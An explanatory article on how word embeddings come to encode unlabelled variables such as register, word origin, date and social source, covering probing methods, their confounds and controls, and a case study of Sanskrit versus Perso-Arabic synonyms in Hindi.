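# What word embeddings encode about the origin, register, date and social source of words

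## How word embeddings are made and how an unlabelled variable gets into them

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the list, usually 100 to 300 numbers long, from the other words that occur nearby in a large body of text (a corpus). Words with similar meanings end up with similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for searching and sorting documents. The program receives only text, without labels showing which Hindi words came from Persian, which words suit a contract better than a chat, what year a text dates from or how its writer votes. Researchers have nevertheless trained simple classifiers that recover such facts from the finished vectors. What these results mean depends on how the information got into the vectors.

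### Words and their neighbours

In the 1950s the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both appear near "eye" and "examined". Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis and often quote Firth's version, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a textbook chapter, illustrate it with a word most readers will not know. Suppose you meet "ongchoi" only in sentences where it is delicious with garlic, superb over rice, or has leaves that go with salty sauces. Spinach, chard and collard greens appear in sentences of the same sort, so you guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is; another English name is water spinach.)

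A program can make the same guess by counting. It takes a window around each occurrence of a word, say four words to the left and four to the right, and tallies what falls inside. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

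Each row is already a crude word vector, and the fruit rows plainly resemble each other more than they resemble the other two. But raw counts mislead, because a common word co-occurs often with nearly everything. The usual remedy is to compare each count with what chance would produce. If two words had nothing to do with each other, the probability of finding them together would be the product of their separate probabilities. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual figure and that product:

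PMI(w, c) = log ( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, works through the table above (with one more column, "result") as if it were the entire corpus. "Cherry" with "pie" makes up 3.8% of all the pairs, about 21 times what chance predicts, for a PMI of 3.0 in natural logarithms. "Information" with "data" makes up 34%, but both words are so common in the table that this is only 1.07 times what chance predicts, for a PMI of 0.07.

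PMI has two weaknesses. It tends to give very rare words very high values, and its negative values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous. Two words that each occur once in a million words should appear together by chance in about one in a trillion word pairs, so showing that they appear together less often than that takes a vast amount of text. Many methods therefore replace every negative value with zero.

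### Word2vec, GloVe and fastText

A row of counts has tens of thousands of entries, one for each word in the vocabulary, and most of them are zero. Three widely used methods produce shorter vectors.

Word2vec came out of Google. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version that learns to distinguish real neighbours from random ones, without building a table of counts. From "a tablespoon of apricot jam" the program takes the true pair "apricot" and "jam", then draws a few random words (k of them) to make false pairs such as "apricot" and "Tolstoy". Every word has one vector for its role as target and another for its role as neighbour. The score of a pair is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up), and a logistic function turns the score into a probability that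 the pair is real. After each guess the program moves the vector for "apricot" slightly towards the one for "jam" and away from the one for "Tolstoy". When training ends, people keep only the vectors.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the nudging converges to. For any one pair, training balances the number of times the pair really occurred against k times the number that chance predicts. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives a dot product of exactly

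w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So the guessing game reproduces the PMI table with the same constant subtracted from every entry. The proof assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair independently. Vectors of 300 numbers are too short for that, so the program can only approximate the table, and it gives up accuracy on rare pairs before frequent ones.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from the table of co-occurrence counts. It fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a correction term for each word, approximates the logarithm of their count, and it gives rare pairs less weight. The correction terms can absorb how common each word is, which leaves the dot product close to PMI. The method builds on ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is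 about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" and "fashion" hardly separate the two, with ice-to-steam ratios of 1.36 and 0.96. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, a contrast of this kind becomes a difference between two vectors, which is a direction in the space. Static vectors of this type are still in use, and Stanford NLP, which maintains GloVe, released a new set in July 2025.

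fastText also uses spelling. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, give a vector to every run of three to six letters and make a word's vector the sum of the vectors for its pieces, plus one for the whole word. "Where" thus shares the piece "her" with many other words, but the complete word "her" also has its own piece, because the program marks where words begin and end. The method can build a vector for a word that never appeared in the corpus. It greatly improved accuracy on questions about grammatical form (from 52.8% to 77.8% in Czech), but helped little or not at all on questions about meaning, and in German it made those results worse. Borrowed words often look borrowed, so a fastText vector may reveal a word's origin through its spelling alone, regardless of the contexts in which the word appears.

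### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, in which a word has one vector whatever the sentence. The static vector for "sharp", for example, is the same in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit" (Barenholtz 2026, *World Properties without World Models*). Language models such as BERT and Llama compute contextual representations, in which a word gets a new vector each time it occurs, shaped by the text around it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month and not the verb, a language model's vectors for the months form a neater circle from layer to layer.

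Static vectors, such as those from word2vec and GloVe, hold less information than contextual ones, but their signals are easier to trace because they involve no computation over the sentence. Anything a classifier finds in a static vector was already in the statistics of which words occur together. Barenholtz therefore treats such findings as a minimum for what a language model should be able to do.

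### Why a variable nobody labelled leaves a trace

"Water" and "H2O" name the same substance, but "H2O" belongs in scientific writing and would look odd in a hiking guide. Jurafsky and Martin count this difference of genre as part of the word's meaning. It is also an example of a hidden variable, a fact about a word or its texts that influences the text but that the model never receives as a label. Hidden variables include register (the variety of language that suits a situation), a word's origin, a text's date and a writer's social group.

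Labels come in later, when another researcher suspects that the vectors carry register. This researcher collects words already marked as formal or informal and fits a probe, a simple model that learns to predict the mark from the vector. The probe uses the labels to learn which pattern to look for, but fitting it doesn't change the vectors, so the labels cannot add the pattern to them. Similarly, Mikolov and colleagues noted that word2vec's vectors for countries and their capitals lined up in a regular way, although the researchers had given the model no information about what a capital is.

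Register can get into word vectors even when the corpus has no register labels. Suppose a corpus is half formal and half informal, and that within each half words occur independently of one another. In a formal text, seeing "commence" then makes "pursuant" no more likely to appear nearby. Real language doesn't work this way, but the assumption removes every link of meaning or topic between words, so any link that remains across the whole corpus must come from register.

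Let f(w) be how often a word occurs in the formal half, per 10,000 words, and i(w) how often in the informal half. The word's lean is

a(w) = (f(w) − i(w)) / (f(w) + i(w))

It runs from −1 for a word that occurs only in informal text to 1 for a word that occurs only in formal text, with 0 for an even spread. If m(w) is the word's average rate over the whole corpus, then its formal rate is m(w) × (1 + a(w)) and its informal rate is m(w) × (1 − a(w)). Two neighbouring words always come from the same half. The probability that they are w and c is therefore the average of the two halves' probabilities:

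P(w, c) = ½ m(w) m(c) (1 + a(w)) (1 + a(c)) + ½ m(w) m(c) (1 − a(w)) (1 − a(c))

Multiply this out and the terms with a single a cancel, which leaves m(w) m(c) (1 + a(w) a(c)). Someone who ignored register and looked only at overall frequencies would expect m(w) m(c). The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is then

P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) = 1 + a(w) a(c)

Suppose "commence" and "pursuant" each occur 9 times per 10,000 words in formal text and once per 10,000 in informal text. Each then has a lean of (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8, so their ratio is 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.64 and their PMI is +0.49. If "gonna" has the opposite rates, its lean is −0.8, and "commence" and "gonna" have a ratio of 0.36 and a PMI of −1.02. "Commence" and "pursuant" do not mean similar things, and the example assumes that neither word affects the other. They co-occur 64% more often than chance only because both are frequent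 in the same texts.

More general theories give the same result. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) explained such vectors by a hidden topic that drifts as a text goes on. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as feminine or masculine, and let each attribute affect co-occurrence independently. In the balanced case, sharing an attribute of strength s multiplies the ratio by 1 + s, and differing on it multiplies the ratio by 1 − s. With leans of 0.8 and −0.8, s is 0.64. Karkada and colleagues average over a continuous variable, the time of year, and get a ratio of 1 plus a term that depends on how far apart the two words' seasons are.

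The even split only simplifies the example. If formal text makes up a tenth of the corpus and the rates stay as above, "commence" and "pursuant" get a ratio of 2.78, "commence" and "gonna" get 0.61, and two informal words that both behave like "gonna" get 1.09. Words of the smaller variety are then strongly associated with each other, while words of the larger one are only weakly associated. Most real corpora are uneven in some such way, so a probe may detect the rarer category much more easily.

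Word vectors with only 300 numbers per word can keep register because very many words lean one way or the other, and each leaning word is shifted a little against all the rest. This makes up for the small size of the effect, a ratio of 1.64 compared with 21 for "cherry" and "pie". Karkada and colleagues show for the seasons that a pattern's weight in the PMI table grows with the number of words that take part in it, and short vectors keep the heaviest patterns. Register also needs few dimensions. In a vocabulary where every lean is 0.8 or −0.8, the PMI table holds just two values, and one constant plus a single +1 or −1 per word reproduces all of it. Korchinski and colleagues prove more generally that with d independent two-valued attributes, the table of logarithms needs at most d + 1 dimensions, and each attribute supplies one of them. Where leans are graded and small, log(1 + x) is close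 to x, so the coordinate is roughly the lean itself.

"Commence" and "pursuant" therefore don't need to appear near each other to have similar vectors. Their vectors are similar because both words often appear near other formal words and rarely near informal ones. Jurafsky and Martin call this sharing of neighbours second-order co-occurrence. Similarly, analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen still work after researchers delete from the corpus the sentences that contain both paired words, a finding Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain.

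Real words also differ in topic and meaning, which affect the words they occur with. If these influences are independent, as Korchinski and colleagues assume, their ratios multiply and the logarithms of those ratios add, so "commence" can sit near "begin" because of its meaning and still be displaced towards "pursuant" because of its register. How close the influences come to being independent in real text has to be measured. Vectors made from Wikipedia text did better on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions when they were built from the logarithm of the ratio rather than the raw ratio, as the theory predicts. This is fairly good evidence that the influences add, but the questions cover grammar and general knowledge and don't test register directly.

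### Two predictions

Under this formula, a word with a lean of 0 has a ratio of 1 with every other word, however strongly the others lean, so its vector carries no information about the variable. Weak leans have little effect because they are multiplied together. Two words with leans of 0.1 have a ratio of 1.01. Karkada and colleagues found a similar pattern with the seasons. After deleting all co-occurrences between the names of months, they could still rebuild the order of the year from strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. A probe for register or origin should therefore do well on words confined to one kind of text and fail on words spread evenly across all kinds. If it also succeeds on the evenly spread words, it is using other information, perhaps their spelling or meaning.

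The other prediction is that the vectors may not reveal which variable a probe has found. The value of 1 + a(w) a(c) depends only on the rates at which words occur in the two halves of the texts, so any variable that divides the texts in the same way leaves the same trace. If the formal half consists of court rulings and the informal half of song lyrics, no analysis of the vectors alone can separate register from subject matter or the writer's profession. Variables that overlap only partly can also be confused. Suppose that age has no effect on word choice within each register, but older people wrote 90% of the formal half and younger people 90% of the informal half. "Commence" then occurs 8.2 times per 10,000 words among older writers and 1.8 times among younger ones, a lean of 0.64 towards older writers. A probe trained on age labels would work well on these vectors by detecting register.

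## How a hidden variable is detected and what can imitate it

Researchers look for a hidden variable in word vectors mainly by drawing an axis between example words, training a probe on labelled words, or searching for the strongest patterns without labels. All three methods return a result even when the vectors don't encode the variable, or encode some other property of the words instead, so much of the work in a good study goes into controls.

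### Axis projection

Suppose the variable is formality. You choose pairs of seed words that differ, as far as possible, only in formality, such as "commence" and "start" or "purchase" and "buy". You then subtract the informal vector from the formal one in each pair and add up the differences:

d = Σ (p − q), over all seed pairs (p, q)

Whatever the two words of a pair have in common cancels out. The score of any other word x is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d:

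score(x) = (x · d) / (‖x‖ ‖d‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the score runs from −1 to 1.

In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, one for meaning and one for register. If "commence" is at (3, 0.8) and "start" is at (3, −0.8), then d is (0, 1.6). "Pursuant" at (−1, 0.8) scores 0.62, and "gonna" at (0.5, −0.8) scores −0.85. "Commence" scores only 0.26, although it has the same register number as "pursuant". This is because the cosine divides by the length of the whole vector, and most of the length of "commence" comes from meaning. Leaving ‖x‖ out of the formula gives the register number itself, which is 0.8 for both "commence" and "pursuant".

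The method needs only a handful of seeds and no training. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used it to order US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 by date, with early and late speeches as seeds. One pair of seeds gave unstable scores, and they recommend at least three. With three, their best model's ranking agreed well with the true order (a Kendall's τ of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). As a control, they took several years of news articles and assigned random seeds to the early and late ends regardless of date, then repeated this with random seeds sorted by date. The sorted seeds ordered the news much better, so the result did not come from drawing just any line through a high-dimensional space.

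The method's weak point is its seeds. If every formal seed is also a legal term, the axis measures legal vocabulary as well as formality, and the two can't be separated using the scores alone. An axis may also be reliable only within the range its seeds cover. Feuerstein and colleagues could order dates between their seeds but could not reliably extend the axis to earlier or later ones. They concluded that the axis tracked changes in the texts' topics rather than time itself.

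### Probes

A probe needs more labelled words, usually at least a few hundred. The commonest kind is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector into a probability:

P(formal | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the known labels of the training words most probable. The points where the predicted probability is one half form a flat surface that separates words predicted to be formal from words predicted to be informal. A typical use of such a classifier is to distinguish Hindi words of Sanskrit origin from those of Perso-Arabic origin.

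For a variable with degrees, such as a year, researchers often use ridge regression. It predicts a number y by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The size of the penalty, λ, has to be chosen using only the training words, because choosing the value that does best on the test words would inflate the test score. Barenholtz, for example, tried a range of values within the training set.

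Logistic and ridge regression are linear, so they miss some patterns. For example, if register is a single coordinate, stylistically marked words, whether very formal or very informal, lie at the two ends and neutral words lie in the middle, so no plane separates the marked words from the neutral ones. A random forest can separate them. It trains many decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and takes their majority vote. Because it is more flexible, it can also fit chance patterns in the data more easily.

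A probe also detects only the properties that researchers chose to test for. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that this limits research to properties with labelled data, which are mostly in English.

### Searching without labels

Principal component analysis finds the direction u along which the vectors vary most. If x̄ is the average vector, it maximises

Σ (u · (xᵢ − x̄))², with ‖u‖ = 1

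Principal component analysis finds the direction u along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to u, and so on. Clustering methods such as k-means sort the vectors into a chosen number of groups, keeping each vector as close as possible to the centre of its group. Neither method uses labels, so neither can memorise them, and Belinkov recommends methods without trained parameters where possible. He describes a project by Michael, Botha and Tenney that learned clusters with only light guidance. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a noun refers to a person, and others matched no category labelled in the usual datasets.

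These methods rank patterns by size, and the pattern for the variable you care about may be small. Karkada and colleagues' result that patterns are larger when more words take part in them suggests that register has a fair chance of appearing among the leading components. The origin of a few hundred loanwords may rank below dozens of topics. Someone also has to interpret the components, which again requires labels. If you compare fifty components with a label and accept any match that passes the usual 5% threshold, you should expect two or three matches by chance.

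### Why only held-out accuracy counts

Put four points at the corners of a square and label each one red or blue. There are 16 ways to do this, and a straight line can separate red from blue in 14 of them. It fails only when diagonally opposite corners match and neighbouring ones don't. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out the general count. For m points described by n numbers each, the number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

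2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. (*Injectivity of ReLU networks*, a 2023 paper on neural networks, restates the theorem in this form.) A plane that need not pass through the origin, like that of a logistic probe, counts as having one extra dimension, so the square has m = 4 and n = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

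With 216 training words and vectors of 200 numbers, n = 201, and a plane can separate all but about one in 10⁴³ of the possible ways to label the words. Even if a coin toss decided whether each word was labelled "formal" or "informal", some plane would almost certainly sort all 216 words without a mistake. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that exactly half of the labellings are separable when the number of words is 2n, which here is 402. At 1,000 words, the share is below one in 10⁸⁰. These figures assume that the points have no special alignment. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when they do, but vectors computed from real text are very unlikely to line up so exactly.

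A perfect score on 216 training words is therefore not evidence of a hidden variable. The probe has to be tested on words it has not seen, where it would get about half right if the labels were coin tosses. Training and test scores can differ greatly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 small neural networks trained as probes on language models' internal vectors, for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Of the 591 that scored almost perfectly on their training examples, 426 failed almost completely on the test examples and 165 did reasonably well.

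Held-out accuracy is itself noisy. With 50 test words in two equally common classes, a probe that is only guessing has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that the embeddings encode the classes. Shuffling the labels among the words, then training and testing again, many times over, shows what scores chance produces. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) used this check on language models that had learned to associate nouns with shapes. A probe picked the right one of ten shapes 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% when the shape labels were shuffled.

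But shuffling the labels rules out only chance, so confounds need separate controls. If formal words are also rarer, longer or more often about law, shuffling breaks those links too, so a probe that detects only rarity will easily beat the shuffled version.

### Memorised words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can simply memorise. They used ELMo, an early model that computes contextual representations, and trained probes to tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech, 45 classes in all. For comparison they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random class, which it kept wherever it occurred. Random classes have nothing to do with language, so the only way to do well is to recognise each word and remember its class. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

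| Probe | Real classes | Random classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score equally well on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words, so its score is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, researchers' most common method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably help.

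*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because giving each word a fixed random class removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "walk" may be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell sharply when the probe used vectors from an untrained model, so control-task accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is still in general use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe performance.

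With static vectors, each word has a single vector and usually appears once in the labelled list. If the training and test sets share no words, a probe can't score well by recalling labels it memorised in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues, partly for this reason, that control tasks don't apply to its own probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the two sets share words and a control probe can score highly by memorising them.

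Keeping the training and test words separate may not be enough, because "commence", "commenced" and "commencing" have similar vectors and a random split will often put one in the training set and another in the test set. Holding out the whole family of forms is safer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes this kind of split for moral judgments, where all the examples with "betray", for instance, stay out of training.

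Probes of word pairs need the same care. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a probe to predict which of two words is more general, as "direction" is more general than "north". It reached an AUC of 0.92 on word2vec vectors and 0.93 on GloVe vectors. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) No pair appeared in both the training and test sets, but individual words could. A probe could therefore learn that "direction" is usually the more general word without comparing it with its partner.

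### Description length

Measuring how hard the labels were to learn can also expose memorising. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the vectors predict the labels well, very few bits are needed.

In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any help, which costs log₂ K bits each when there are K classes. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

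L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

with the sum running over all the labels after the first block. Take 216 words with two possible labels. Sending them all without a probe costs 216 bits. If Alice sends 16 that way, and the probe then gives the right label a probability of 0.9 every time, the other 200 cost 0.15 bits each and the total is about 46 bits. Memorising saves nothing here, because the probe always has to predict labels it has not yet received.

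Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which has one vector per word, a large probe got 93.7% of the real classes right and 96.3% of the random ones. By accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode random classes better than parts of speech. The code was shorter for the real classes, as it should be, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. On this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of the ten probe designs they tried, and code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Some later studies report both measures, including *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which found that the trends generally agreed for the age and gender of writers.

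You cannot tell from code length which property makes the labels easy to learn. If rarity predicts formality, the code for formality labels will be short for that reason.

### Word frequency

In theory, a word's frequency should not affect its vector, because each word's average rate cancels out of the ratio 1 + a(w) a(c). In practice it does, partly because PMI and short vectors both handle rare words poorly. Word2vec also updates a word's own vector only when the word occurs in the text, so a rare word's vector stays closer to its random starting point.

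Word frequency often correlates with the variable under study. "Commence" is rarer than "start", and many loanwords are rarer than their native synonyms. A probe trained to detect register or origin from such words may detect rarity instead. Frequency can also distort measurements of bias that compare common names with rare ones.

The length of a vector may reflect word frequency. Klubička and Kelleher tested length by itself by replacing all the numbers in each vector with random ones and rescaling the result to the original length. With GloVe vectors trained on artificial text, which a program generated by moving at random through a dictionary database, a probe could still predict which of two words was more general with an AUC of 0.66. With GloVe vectors trained on ordinary text, the AUC was 0.50, which is chance level. They attribute the difference to the distribution of words in the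 training data. They did not measure frequency, so this evidence is indirect, but it shows that a property of the corpus can affect vector length and help a probe.

You can control for word frequency by pairing each formal word with an informal one that is about as common in the corpus, and dropping words that have no partner. You can also train a probe on frequency alone. If it gets 75% right and the probe on the full vectors gets 80%, frequency could account for most of the result. Scaling every vector to the same length is a weaker control, since frequency may also affect direction.

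### Spelling

Spelling can imitate a hidden variable mainly in fastText, which builds word vectors partly from letter sequences. A probe for Greek origin in English, for example, could rely on "psy" and "phy". Language models also assemble many words from pieces, and Barenholtz notes that one model, Pythia, splits 97% of place and personal names into several pieces.

Whether spelling counts as a confound depends on the claim. Spelling is a real clue to a word's origin, and someone who only wants to sort words should use it. Someone who claims that a word's contexts reveal its origin has to exclude spelling, most simply by using word2vec or GloVe vectors, which are computed without it. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests a more general safeguard, developed for checking whether a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions. It requires a control with randomised labels and a comparison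 with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. For word origin, that classifier would use only letters, and the probe on the vectors would have to beat it.

### Topic

Topic is the hardest confound to control for. If topic and the hidden variable divide the texts in the same way, vectors computed from those texts can't separate the two, so researchers have to control for topic through their choice of words and texts.

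A useful first check on a probe is how well word counts alone do the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained probes on a language model to tell which of six levels of thinking a question demands, from recalling facts upwards. The probes reached 90% accuracy. A classifier that used only word counts, with more weight on distinctive words, reached 73%, and guessing would give 16.7%. The paper reasonably concludes that surface wording does not fully explain the result, but wording alone covers about three-quarters of the gap between guessing and the probes.

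Removing the obvious words is not a sufficient control. Barenholtz used short stories in which a character feels one of twelve emotions, written by a language model told never to name the emotion. A probe using averages of static word vectors still identified the emotion in 41% to 51% of the stories, against 8.3% for guessing. A story about grief has much of the vocabulary of grief even without the word "grief". The test stories were on topics kept out of training, so the probe could not have relied on the subject matter of particular stories.

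Holding out whole groups in this way is the best general defence against mistaking topic for the hidden variable. For example, you might train a formality probe on words from medicine and cooking, then test it on words from law. If it learned that medical words are formal and kitchen words are not, its accuracy will drop towards chance. Random splits don't reveal this because every subject appears in both the training and test sets.

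Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places from their names and measured success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. With random splits, R² lay between 0.48 and 0.89, depending on the vectors. When he left out one continent at a time, it fell below zero for both static vectors and language models, meaning that guessing the average location would have worked better. This test is harsh because the probe must predict coordinates outside the range of its training data, so the vectors may still contain geographic information. But the failure suggests that the probe had learned which places belong to the same region rather than a map.

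### Information that nothing uses

A probe that passes all these tests shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that anything uses it. A table of static vectors does no computation, so the question of use arises only when a program, such as a language model, takes the vectors as input.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can recover a property that could not have helped a model with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these models' sentence vectors 78% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the models started with. In a further comparison, replacing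 those with random vectors cut the probes' accuracy from 75–84% to 60–63%.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model scores two answers, A and B, and chooses the one with the higher score. A always scores 0, and B scores −2 or −1 depending on a hidden variable. A probe that reads B's score recovers the variable perfectly, but the model always answers A.

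To find out whether a model uses a variable, you have to change the variable inside the model and see whether the output changes. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal vectors, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. But when Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's vectors in 2021, they found that some properties that probes could easily detect mattered little to the model's predictions.

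Ravichander and colleagues think a probe's negative result can be more informative than a positive one, but *Excess Separability* calls it weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at that point in the model. The second view seems right for linear probes, because they easily miss a variable whose two extremes belong in the same class.

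### A checklist

These questions apply to any claim that word vectors encode a hidden variable.

- How many held-out words did the researchers test, and how does the score compare with the scores from shuffled labels?
- Could forms of the same word, or near-duplicates, be in both the training and the test set?
- How well does a classifier do with only the frequency of each word, only its letters, or only its subject area?
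- If the vectors come from fastText or a language model, did anyone rule out spelling?
- Does the probe still work on a group of words, such as a subject area, that it never saw in training?
- Does it fail on words that are spread evenly across both kinds of text, as it should if it detects the variable through context?
- If the claim is that a model uses the variable, did anyone change it inside the model and observe a change in the output?

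## Sanskrit and Perso-Arabic words in Hindi

Hindi has two words for many things. "Nation" can be "rashtra", which comes from Sanskrit, the classical language of Hindu scripture and scholarship, or "qaum", an Arabic word that reached India through Persian. Such pairs are a good test of whether word vectors carry information beyond meaning, because the two words mean nearly the same thing but have different histories. Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, trained a classifier on 135 of these pairs, and it gave the right origin for about 88% of words it had not seen. That figure holds up fairly well, but it is much less clear what the classifier detected.

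### Two sources of vocabulary

Between the 11th and 18th centuries Persian spread across almost all of the Indian subcontinent as a language of courts and administration, and people who wanted a government post or a literary career had to learn it. Persian had already taken in many Arabic words, so linguists call the words Hindi borrowed from it Perso-Arabic. These words didn't replace the older vocabulary, and Hindi speakers still choose between the two.

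That choice often depends on register. Banerjee and Varshney (2026), in *A Pāṇinian Foundation for Indic Language Processing*, describe everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu as close to dialects of one language. In formal use, Hindi draws on Sanskrit and Urdu on Persian and Arabic, so heavily that speakers of one can no longer follow the other. A Hindi writer who picks "rashtra" is therefore often writing formally. Computational Stylistics' *Hindi*, the web page of the project behind Bakowski's study, adds that the choice can depend on a person's social class, education and taste.

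Hindi's Sanskrit vocabulary has two layers. Writers took words such as "rashtra" and "rakt" (blood) straight from Sanskrit, and these tend to sound learned. "Pani" (water) and "sapna" (dream) also go back to Sanskrit, but they changed form over centuries of ordinary speech and are now everyday words. Bakowski's Sanskrit class contains both layers.

### The experiment

Many linguists hold that any two words differ at least slightly in meaning or use. Bakowski wanted to test this quantitatively, which researchers had rarely done. He picked the 135 synonym pairs by hand, relying partly on intuition, because no objective procedure exists for choosing synonyms and Hindi dictionaries often disagree. He aimed for varied subjects and parts of speech, and he avoided words with two unrelated meanings because a static embedding would blend them. For example, "dam" is both a Persian word for spirit or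 life and a Sanskrit word for self-control.

Bakowski trained word2vec on a Hindi corpus of about 768 million tokens (running words and punctuation marks), distributed by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. He used 200 numbers per word and a window of five words on either side, and left out words that occurred fewer than 10 times. Raising that limit to 100 or 150 made no significant difference, so the unreliable vectors of very rare words probably had little effect on the result.

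Word2vec ignores spelling, so a probe on its vectors cannot recognise Perso-Arabic loanwords by their letters. A fastText probe could have done so, because Hindi can mark Perso-Arabic sounds such as q and z with a dot under the letter. Many writers leave out these dots, so Bakowski standardised them in the words he studied. Otherwise, word2vec would have produced separate vectors for different spellings of the same word.

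The classifier was a random forest of 50 decision trees. Each tree asks yes-or-no questions about single numbers in the vector, for instance whether the 37th number is above 0.2. At each step it picks the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. It measures the mixture in a group by the Gini impurity,

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the share of Sanskrit words in the group. An even mixture scores 0.5 and a pure group scores 0. A tree could ask at most five questions in a row, which limits how closely it can fit its training words.

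Bakowski trained the forest on a random 216 of the 270 words and tested it on the other 54. He repeated this 100,000 times with a new split each time and counted how often the forest misclassified each word.

### Accuracy and dimensions

Guessing would give 50%. The forest averaged about 88%, with scores between 79% and 95% depending on the split.

Bakowski then used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to measure how much each of the 200 numbers affected the forest's predictions. No number stood out, and even the most influential one moved predictions only between −0.10 and +0.06. He also trained forests on only the first n numbers, for every n from 1 to 200. Accuracy was low at first, passed 80% at around 50 numbers and rose slowly after that. Choosing the n numbers at random gave a bumpier curve of the same shape.

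He takes this as a sign that the information is spread evenly across the space. In one sense it is, but the 200 positions have no meaning of their own, because word2vec's training depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together. A variable that takes up one direction will normally have a small share in nearly all the positions, and the first 50 will be as informative as any other 50. Bakowski's findings are what you would expect if origin, or something correlated with it, were a single direction.

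Axis projection would test this more directly, with the synonym pairs as seeds. You could build the axis from 108 of the pairs and check whether the Sanskrit word scores higher than its Perso-Arabic partner in the other 27. If it nearly always did, one direction would be enough to separate the two groups.

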